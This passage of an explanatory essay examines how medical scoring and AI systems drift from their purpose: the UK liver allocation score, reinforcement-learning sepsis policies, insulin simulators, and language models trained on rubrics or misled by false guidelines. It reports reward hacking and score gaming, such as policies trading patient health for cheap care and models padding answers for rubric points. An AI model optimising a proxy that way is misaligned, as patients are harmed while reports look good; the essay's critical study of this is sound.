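Part of the problem was the choice of baseline year, a technical detail that doctors would be unlikely to question. Each model starts from the survival curve of a typical patient who joined the list in a particular year, then adjusts it for the individual. For all new patients, the developers used the earliest year in the data, which was 2006 for those without cancer and 2009 for those with it. In simulations with updated data, a cancer patient ranked first for 3% of donors when the models used the earliest year and 21% when they used the latest.

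A new working group tried 14 versions of the score. It rejected several for giving cancer patients too few livers and two for giving them too many. Because few patients remain on the list beyond two years, the group eventually replaced the starting curves with ones based largely on published research. For cancer, it used the survival of people who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one. In the version the group recommended, cancer patients ranked first for 15% of donors. The updated score took effect on 4 October 2022.

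This correction lowered the simulated total of patients' survival from 4,086 years under the original score to 3,886 under the recommended version, or about 5%, while deaths and removals from the list barely changed, from 49 to 48. The totals depend on the group's own survival models, but the group seems to have given up some of the survival the score was meant to maximise so that cancer patients would have fairer access. Fair access was evidently part of the goal, but the formula had no term for it, so the group pursued it indirectly by choosing between sets of survival predictions.

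Cancer patients also tend to be older, so giving them more livers left fewer for the young.

| Age | Patients on the list, 2018–19 | Share who actually received a transplant | Share in the simulation of the recommended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |

The third column shows that the original scheme had a less extreme effect in practice than the modelled scores suggest. Patients in their sixties did best, those under 30 did nearly as well, and people in their thirties and forties had the lowest chance. The simulation favours the oldest group more strongly. This may be partly because it always gives the liver to the top-ranked patient, whereas surgeons can decline an offer. NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged in the same paper that more livers would go to older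 patients, and attributed this to the higher priority for cancer.

Some specialists defended the score's treatment of cancer patients. A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues describes two replies published in The Lancet. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and tend to do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, a severity score that critics had proposed instead, has its own problems with cancer patients. The first reply gives a reason for some cancer patients to wait, but it does not explain why a tumour should increase anyone's predicted survival.

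### Two smaller changes

On 23 May 2023, after discussions in two of its committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for inpatient status to zero in the score for patients without cancer, so the score no longer depended on whether they were in hospital. However, inpatients had been at higher risk. In the 2018–19 records, 12% of them died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 4% of outpatients.

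An earlier change to the liver scheme was accidental. It went in untested on 11 September 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new versions of its kidney and pancreas schemes, and it altered how many patients appeared in the ranking when a liver became available. Staff removed it eight days later. As with the amiodarone alert, the fault was introduced during work on something else, but here someone noticed it within days.

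### Did the scheme save lives?

The scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the waiting list fell after its introduction. Survival after transplantation did not worsen in the first two years. The researchers who modelled the Edinburgh records also accept that short-term deaths on the list fell.

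Narayanan and colleagues agree that the scheme saved more lives than the system it replaced, but they doubt that its predictions of survival after transplantation contributed much. They suggest instead that the score measures need better than the old formula did. Another possible reason is the move from regional lists to a national one, which would have helped very ill patients in areas where livers had been scarce. The national list and the score started at the same time, so comparing deaths before and after 2018 can't separate their effects.

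Later results are less encouraging than the early ones. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. These years are harder to compare because the pandemic interrupted the scheme for over three months in 2020. Survival at 90 days and at one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

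The review also finds a statistically significant change in the ages of recipients of livers from brain-dead donors. A change in who joins the list probably doesn't explain this, because the median age of new adult patients has stayed between 54 and 56. None of the review's survival measures extends beyond two years. They can show whether people die while waiting, but not how many decades of life the scheme gains or loses by choosing one recipient over another.

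### The score in 2026

A formal review of the scheme was under way by early 2025. In April, a group of charities asked for the calculation to be peer reviewed and shared openly, in a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The formal review had a draft report by September. According to PSC Support's response, the draft recommended that a revised score should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a score based on need that included quality of life as well as the risk of death, a tool that would let people calculate the score themselves, and an appeals process. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but worried about how long they would take, because some changes that NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers had agreed had gone more than five years without being carried out.

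The proposal would openly rank patients by need. The existing score already mainly measures need, although its designers meant it to measure benefit.

At the end of 2025, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and would be implemented, but gave no date for a new score. The announcement appeared in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the newsletter that NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director for transplantation writes for clinicians. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant still described the scheme as using the Transplant Benefit Score, so it had apparently not yet begun to replace it.

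## What happens when a treatment policy is trained on an imperfect reward?

The liver score ranks patients for a single operation. In intensive care, doctors treat the same patient repeatedly, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next. A patient with sepsis may need fluid at noon, a drug to raise blood pressure at four o'clock and less of both by midnight, and doctors may not know for weeks whether the patient will survive. Reinforcement learning suits problems like this because it can evaluate a series of actions by its final result. Developers don't tell the software which treatment is right at each step, so the reward has to define everything the treatment is meant to achieve.

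### States, actions and returns

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) explains how the basic terms apply to medicine. A state summarizes the patient's condition at one moment, with details such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age. An action is a treatment, such as a particular dose. After each action the patient moves to a new state, and the software receives a reward, which may be zero. A policy assigns an action to every state. Most methods assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

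The software tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

```
return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ
```

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action and rₙ the reward after the last. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the only reward is +100 for survival, γ is 0.99 and the software chooses a treatment every four hours. A patient who recovers after 18 steps (three days) gives a return of about 84, and one who recovers after six steps gives about 95. Discounting therefore slightly favours quick recoveries, whether or not the developers intended this.

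To find a good policy, the software estimates what each action is worth in each state:

```
value of an action = average of (next reward + γ × value of the next state)
```

The value of a state is the value of its best action. The software starts with rough guesses and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, so a reward at the end of treatment gradually affects the values of earlier decisions.

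### A reward for short stays

Survival gives infrequent and late feedback, so developers often add other terms to the reward. Length of stay appeals to them because every hospital records it and beds are scarce. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out that including it can reward premature discharge.

In this invented example, a patient is recovering from an infection, and the software can recommend discharge today or after two more days. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive a month later and −100 if not, minus a penalty for each extra day in hospital. Future rewards are not discounted.

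| | Discharge today | Stay two more days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive after a month | 96% | 98% |
| Average reward for survival or death | 92 | 96 |
| Total with a penalty of 1 point a day | 92 | 94 |
| Total with a penalty of 3 points a day | 92 | 90 |

The software keeps the patient in hospital when the penalty is 1 point but sends the patient home when it is 3 points. For every 1,000 patients discharged early, 20 more die. The policy reverses once the penalty exceeds 2 points, even though the patients and the treatment are the same.

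The difference between survival and death is 200 points, so a developer who sets a penalty of 3 points per day has made one death equal to about 67 days in hospital. Few hospitals would agree to that trade-off if asked directly. A penalty of zero isn't obviously right either, because long stays expose patients to infections and keep beds from other people.

The result also depends on which days the penalty covers. Suppose 20% of patients discharged today return for an average of six days, compared with 5% of those who stay longer. If the 3-point penalty also covers days after readmission, the totals become 88.4 for discharge today and 89.1 for staying, so the software keeps the patient after all. A developer whose records list each admission separately could easily leave those days out.

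### Learning from records alone

Software that learns to play a game can try a bad move and see what happens. Letting software experiment on patients in intensive care would be unethical, so developers usually train treatment policies on records of what doctors did. This is called offline reinforcement learning.

A mistake in the reward is hard to notice when a policy is tested only on old patient records. If a hospital followed the early-discharge policy, staff would see patients coming back sicker. With old records, developers instead estimate the policy's average return using the same reward that trained it, so a policy that sends patients home too early scores well in testing for the same reason it did in training.

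Records also mislead when they lack the reason for a doctor's choice. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in the same recorded state, half look grey and sweaty. A certain drug lowers mortality among the grey patients from 50% to 40% but makes no difference to the others, 10% of whom die either way. If doctors give the drug to all the grey patients and nobody else, the records show 40% mortality with the drug and 10% without it. A policy trained on those records withholds the drug from everyone, and deaths rise from 25 to 30. The reward was correct, but the records left out the patients' appearance, which determined who got the drug. Missing information also led a model to rate asthma as protective in pneumonia.

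*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with real data. Policies trained on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records contained almost no examples of leaving them untreated, the software rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

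Having too few options can also distort a policy. When the same researchers let the software decide only whether to ventilate patients, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once they added fluids and blood-pressure drugs to its options.

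### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can damage them. Specialists disagree about the right balance. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to this choice in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

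They took 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital and used 80% of them for training. For each four-hour period they had 48 facts about the patient, and they grouped similar periods into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end of the record, and it was +100 if the patient was still alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

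To help keep the software from learning the wrong lessons from this reward, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment as futile, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. They also excluded treatments that doctors had rarely used for patients in a given state.

They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because the data did not include survival at 90 days. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients who had happened to receive doses close to the recommended ones.

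If we ignore discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 8% of patients dying and 56.9 to about 22%. The conversion is rough, since the real death rate in those hospitals was 16.4%, but it still implies a very large benefit from adjusting two familiar treatments. The investigators noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new life-saving treatments for the disease had failed, so a benefit this large is a reason to look closely at how they estimated it.

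### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

No doctor had followed the AI Clinician's advice, so the investigators estimated its value from patients whose treatment happened to resemble it. The method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

```
weight = product, over all steps, of
         (probability that the policy picks the treatment given)
         ÷ (probability that doctors pick it)
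```

If a policy always recommends exactly one treatment, a single disagreement with the treatment a patient received makes that patient's weight zero and removes them from the calculation. Gottesman and colleagues found that, of 3,855 patients in their test set, an average of only 25 had received exactly what the policy recommended throughout. Those 25 were also unrepresentative, having stayed in intensive care for about four periods on average, compared with 13 for patients in general.

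To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues assumed in the calculation that their policy would choose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time, so every patient kept some weight. But if the 1% is shared equally among the other 24 actions, one disagreement cuts a patient's weight about 2,400-fold compared with an agreement on a treatment that doctors chose equally often. The estimate therefore still depends mainly on patients whose doctors did almost exactly what the software would have done.

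The investigators also built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest guaranteed minimum value by this method. Choosing the highest of 500 uncertain estimates tends to favour policies whose value was overestimated by chance, as well as good policies. The test on other hospitals guards against luck in the Boston data, but it estimated value the same way, so it would not remove a bias in the method.

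The low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is weaker evidence for a policy than it looks. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and found the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. But the plots for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three plots were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the doses that survivors received.

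Their paper appeared several months before the AI Clinician paper, and Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal co-wrote both. The team therefore knew of these problems, and it called for clinical trials in the original article.

### The policy of giving no drugs

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) started from a result in the figures of the AI Clinician article. Its investigators had estimated, for comparison, the value of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone. In most of the 500 versions, this policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment decisions.

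Jeter and colleagues argued that a policy could score well in the evaluation simply by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but it barely affected the policy's score if the policy would have treated the patient differently.

They also criticised the reward. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes, but the software received a reward only for survival three months later. A patient's pressure could also collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one four-hour period. The average might then look normal, and the software could learn that people with normal blood pressure benefit from the drug.

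Jeter and colleagues built their own version using data from 5,366 patients to see what such a policy would do, and showed its advice for one of those patients. For much of a 15-hour stretch, the software suggested no treatment while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

The AI Clinician's developers replied in March in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They objected that the attempted reproduction used a different model and a small fraction of the original data, limited to patients who had received both treatments, and that one patient's chart proves nothing about a policy. These objections are fair. The chart shows that a similar system can give alarming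 advice, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician did.

They also gave good reasons for using a long-term reward. Randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets in sepsis, and some treatments that improve short-term measurements reduce long-term survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. A reward for normal blood pressure would have been easier to learn from, but a worse proxy for what patients want.

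Their reply about the no-drug policy is less reassuring. They said it scored well because the patients who had received no drugs were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. But in explaining the no-drug policy's score this way, they accepted that the method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above real doctors. The AI Clinician's score may have been less biased than the no-drug policy's, but nobody could tell by how much without treating patients.

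### Adding penalties for dangerous doses

Several of the same researchers later checked the AI Clinician for decisions that most specialists would consider dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four such decisions, including giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

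Doctors made one of these decisions 21,489 times across 984,269 points in the Boston records. The original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times, or 6% less often. The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each such decision and retrained the software, which reduced the number to 18,929. They chose 30 by trial and error as a penalty large enough to change the policy.

The new penalty shifted the policy towards low doses of vasopressor for more patients. It did not eliminate the dangerous decisions, because software that maximises total reward will still choose a penalised action if the expected gain elsewhere is larger than the penalty. Zhao therefore argues that absolute prohibitions should not be encoded only as large negative rewards.

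Some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions may also have been reasonable. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to have patients who were less ill in other ways, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated it deliberately. The penalty would apply to the software in those cases too.

The study estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival and death still counted for +100 and −100, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died and 0 would mean that about half did. But fewer than one in five of the Boston patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days. These values may help compare versions of the software, but they are not believable forecasts of survival.

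### Insulin in a simulator

A simulator can show what would happen to patients under a policy trained on a flawed reward, which old records cannot. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, and too much or too little can be dangerous. In SimGlucose, a program based on an FDA-approved simulator, software chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient and the program calculates how the patient's glucose responds.

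Alexander Pan and colleagues used it in 2022 to study rewards that differ from the true objective. Their proxy was a measure of health risk, and the true objective was the patient's expected cost. Cost matters because a treatment plan that ignores the price of insulin is of little use to someone who can't pay for it.

Pan and colleagues ran similar experiments on simulated traffic and a simulated pandemic. They varied how strongly the software could optimise by changing the size of the model, the length of training, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable software often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, when the software switched to a different kind of behaviour. A developer who tested only weaker versions would have had no warning of this drop. These findings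 describe the experiments as a group, so they do not establish that insulin dosing has such a threshold.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used the same simulator but swapped the two objectives, making cost the proxy and health the true goal. They started with a base policy, an ordinary way of dosing insulin. Under that policy, cheaper care and better health tended to go together, so cost looked like a reasonable proxy. They then trained software to maximise the cost-based reward and measured the simulated patient's health.

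| Policy | Health score, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for doses unlike the base policy's | −74.8 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual combinations of patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

Training on cost alone made the health score about eight times worse than under the base policy. Cost and health were correlated only in the situations that ordinary dosing produces, and the software reached other situations where care cost little and the patient was very ill.

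Comparing the two penalties in the table shows how this can happen gradually. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at each step, so that no single dose looks strange, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual doses does little to prevent this, but penalising unusual patient states works much better because it covers the glucose levels that those doses lead to. Outside the simulator, checking how often software agrees with doctors on each dose could likewise miss a small error that always goes in the same direction.

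Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much the true reward can change. It depends on the gain in proxy reward, the correlation between the two rewards and how far the new policy departs from the situations that the base policy produces. The penalty they derive from it is:

```
penalty = σ × √(1 − r²) × distance from the base policy
```

Here σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy, and r is the proxy reward's correlation with the true reward. If r is 1, there is no penalty. If r is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.8, so the software has to stay much closer to ordinary practice. But a developer who cannot write down the true reward cannot calculate r exactly. The scores in the table come from the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which they could identify only because the simulator gave them the patient's true health score.

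Two more studies have used the same pair of objectives. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), training on the financial cost of insulin and hospital visits again produced a policy that kept spending low but did not minimise the patient's health risk. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same task to test another defence against reward hacking.

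The experiments involved no real patients, and the FDA approved only the simulator, not the dosing policies that researchers train in it. The experiments are good evidence that optimising a plausible proxy can cause severe harm, because the researchers knew the true objective and could measure the damage. They do not show how often a hospital would choose such a reward, or whether its staff would let a patient's glucose drift for so long.

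### How far these policies have reached patients

By 2026, most research on reinforcement learning in medicine still ended with a policy that scored well on old records. Zhao's September 2026 review says the field has produced many policies but little evidence from using them, and notes that studies of acute care commonly rely on one or two intensive-care databases. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, calls for prospective tests with safety-focused outcomes before any such model guides bedside treatment.

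Researchers have brought the AI Clinician closer to use by doctors without treating patients with it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) presents a screen that displays its recommendations beside a patient's history, as a first step towards practice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested its suggested doses on 24 written patient scenarios. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), clinicians received safe and unsafe sepsis recommendations in a physical simulation of intensive care.

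Reinforcement learning has advanced further in phone apps that encourage exercise or remind people to take their medicine, where a wrong decision usually means an annoying message. Researchers can test these apps by repeatedly randomizing whether a person receives a prompt. The apps' rewards are often based on short-term behaviour, such as whether someone went for a walk after a prompt, and Zhao notes that whether more of that behaviour leads to lasting improvements in health is a separate question.

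## Do language models follow the words or the clinical purpose?

A treatment policy such as the AI Clinician learns only from the records and rewards its developers supply. A language model has also learned from a large amount of text, including explanations of why doctors do what they do. If a hospital asked one to remind doctors about thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, it might recognise the drug under an unfamiliar brand name. It might also infer that a patient who stopped taking the drug last month still needs the test, even though the instructions covered neither case.

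But language models have specifications too. Developers train them with scores that reinforce some answers over others, and hospitals direct them with written instructions. Both the scores and the instructions can leave out part of the goal, so it matters what a model does when the words and the clinical purpose conflict.

### Familiar cases with one fact changed

A high mark in a medical exam does not show that a language model follows the clinical purpose, because it may have learned which answers usually go with which words. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert confirmed that this was the only correct choice in 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study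 finds*. A model that understands the medicine should reject the other options, while one that relies on familiar pairings will pick whichever sounds most likely. DeepSeek's model got six of the 68 wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26, as Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reported. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found a substantial drop in accuracy when no listed answer was correct.

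Some of these errors may come from exam habits, since "none of the above" is seldom the right answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions closer to Meehl's broken-leg cases for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In one, a patient on an anticoagulant is less alert than normal. Doctors would usually order a scan to look for bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain because of a birth defect, so the right answer is to gather more information. In another, staff have an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

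The four best models scored between 48% and 52%. Five physicians averaged 66%.

Newer models soon caught up with the physicians. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and it, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Grok 4 were all statistically indistinguishable from the physicians. GPT-5.1 ignored the worthless blood pressure reading and treated the patient based on his condition. Of the 20 questions that most physicians had missed, Claude reliably answered 55% correctly and 25% incorrectly.

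This is good evidence that language models can handle exceptions that fixed rules miss. A rule that orders a scan for every drowsy patient on an anticoagulant would fail the first question every time. But the comparison group was only five physicians, and the questions were public, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. *MedEinst* (2026), which changes details in diagnostic cases, found leading models "severely susceptible to statistical shortcuts" despite high accuracy on the original cases. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran Kim's questions on 61 models. The models averaged only 36.8%, but many were small.

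Companies have since released several stronger models. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (August 2026), which tested 16 models on reasoning about patients' health records, overall scores ranged from 0.549 to 0.703, with Claude Opus 5 the highest. The leading models still made many mistakes, but this was a different kind of test, so the results do not show how they would do on Kim's questions.

### Believing a false rule

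A model that changes its answer when it is given a real exception may do the same when it is given an invented one. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions. Each sentence supported a wrong answer, for example by misstating a treatment threshold. Some of the sentences were attributed to a guideline or a discharge note, some to the patient, and some had no stated source.

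Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right. False statements presented as official misled the models most often, at 69.5%, and invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason to avoid a drug, misled them 64.1% of the time. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the misled models' answers saw potential for serious harm in 38.2% of them.

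High accuracy on the original questions gave little protection. With both models set to reason before answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.5% of them correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 81.3%, but Gemini then gave up 65.0% of its correct answers and GPT-5.4 gave up 36.1%. When the models received a true statement for the right answer alongside false ones for all the others, average accuracy recovered to 70.5%.

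It is unclear whether a model should ignore a guideline it has been shown, because hospitals have local protocols that differ from textbooks and want software to follow them. A doctor could look up a surprising guideline before acting, whereas the test simply asked for an answer. The false sentences may also have made a few of the original answers debatable, since clinicians judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3% of their reviews. Even so, the result matters to any hospital that writes instructions for a model. If the instructions contain an outdated threshold, the model may well apply it even when it has learned the correct one elsewhere, much as the amiodarone alert kept looking for code 40.

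### Fewer questions, higher scores

Language models are better at answering exam questions, which supply the facts, than at gathering the facts themselves. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported that 21 models usually reached the right final diagnosis when they had all the information, but did poorly at the earlier steps.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, examined how training affects those earlier steps. They used MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model from Google, and three simulated tasks:

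- In refill triage, the model decides whether to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. It can ask about 12 findings, including signs of declining kidney function.
- In acute diagnostics, a patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the model can ask about 18 findings before choosing among actions that range from routine evaluation to emergency treatment.
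- In dosing, it can ask about six findings before choosing no anticoagulant, a reduced dose or a full one, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

At each turn the model either asks about one finding or makes its final decision. A simulator answers from the patient's hidden record. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the ideal series of questions for every case.

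They compared two main rewards:

```
outcome reward      = value of the final decision − 0.03 × number of questions
step-by-step reward = outcome reward + λ × total reduction in uncertainty
```

The second reward gives credit for each informative question. If the findings so far make an emergency as likely as not, and the next answer raises the probability to 90%, uncertainty (measured as entropy) falls by about 0.37. With λ set at 0.2, that question adds 0.07 to the reward and incurs a penalty of 0.03, so asking it increases the total reward even if the answer does not change the decision. A third method trained information gathering and decision making separately, with a different reward for each.

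The researchers then scored every version on 60 new cases, using only the outcome reward. These results are for acute diagnostics, where the ideal policy asks about 3.9 questions.

| Training | Average score | Average score in emergencies | Moderate cases with a near-ideal attempt | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
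| Step-by-step reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate practice | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The fourth column counts moderately serious cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the ideal score, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it usually does.

Training on the outcome reward raised the average score but lowered the score in emergencies. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the ideal policy asked four questions, started emergency treatment and scored 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17.

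The reward clearly penalised that mistake, but emergencies made up only two of the 60 test cases, so the drop in the emergency score lowered the overall average by about 0.002. Asking 0.7 fewer questions per case raised it by about 0.02. Training a model to maximise the average therefore rewards asking fewer questions far more than handling emergencies well.

The step-by-step reward improved the model's results, most convincingly in the 35 moderate cases, but the model still asked about half as many questions as it should have. Two emergencies are too few to show whether the reward made the model safer in emergencies. The model that practised separately did best in emergencies partway through training, then lost that advantage while still asking too many questions. When it was doing best in emergencies, the share of harmless cases with a near-ideal attempt had fallen from 48% to 4%, because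 it kept investigating people who needed no investigation.

In the dosing task, the results depended on the size of λ. The ideal policy asks about 2.8 questions. After training on the outcome reward, the model averaged 1.4 and stopped after one question in 91% of attempts. It tended to treat aggressively on very little information, which happened to suit patients at high risk of clots. Setting λ to 0.1 raised the average to 2.7 questions, and 0.2 raised it to 4.1. The version that asked 2.7 questions scored slightly lower on average than the one that asked 1.4 (−0.036 against −0.012), but Murphy and Saenz preferred it because they wanted decisions based on evidence, which the outcome reward did not measure.

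The refill task began with a model that had learned to ask careful questions by imitating 800 example dialogues. Further training on the outcome reward raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case. But its score in high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032, below that of the original untrained model. The step-by-step reward did hardly any better, with a high-risk score of 0.043.

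Murphy and Saenz warn that a refill system trained this way could silently skip a kidney check to ask one fewer question, and that an acute care system could appear good at catching emergencies because it sends nearly everyone for urgent treatment. Both examples are hypothetical. The study measured how many questions the model dropped but did not report how often the kidney check was among them.

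Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for gaps in the example dialogues. When the researchers removed every high-risk case from the examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so training had no successes to reward. When they kept 30% of those cases, the model sometimes handled emergencies well, but further training with either of the newer methods made near-ideal attempts rarer.

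These results come from one small model and invented patients, and no clinician had checked the values assigned to each decision. Only the comparison of outcome and step-by-step rewards in acute diagnostics used more than one training run. A larger penalty for missed emergencies might also have changed the results. Still, the study shows how a sensible-sounding reward that counts both correct decisions and wasted questions can lead a model to stop asking too soon.

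### Points for covering the list

Many medical questions have no single correct answer to reward. A parent who writes that a baby has a fever needs advice that is accurate, clear and suitably urgent, and a single number captures this poorly. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to train health models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. They found that a reusable set of criteria worked about as well as rubrics people had written for each question, and cost much less to produce.

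The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 with criteria from physicians. Another language model checks an answer against each criterion, and bad advice can lose points. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

Adding up points lets minor advice make up for a serious omission. In this invented example, a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, who needs to see a doctor urgently.

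| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions feeding and fluids | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions light clothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 11 | 45% | 55% |

Answer B wins, although a parent who followed it might stay at home.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in models trained on medical rubrics. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and measured its HealthBench score. They also measured the appropriateness of its answers, meaning whether each answer gets the main decision right for the particular person. They judged this against a separate set of physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training.

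| Training | HealthBench score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Rubric points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups that also fail for specific mistakes | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote answers about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Shortening the answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause of the drop in appropriateness.

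The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion prohibited it.

All-or-nothing groups reduce this incentive, because a model gets no credit for mentioning fluids if it misses the urgent advice in the same group. But the best version recovered only about 40% of the lost appropriateness. Training the model to imitate good example answers from the same rubric collection worked much better. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and the HealthBench score by about nine points, though it reduced accuracy on MedQA.

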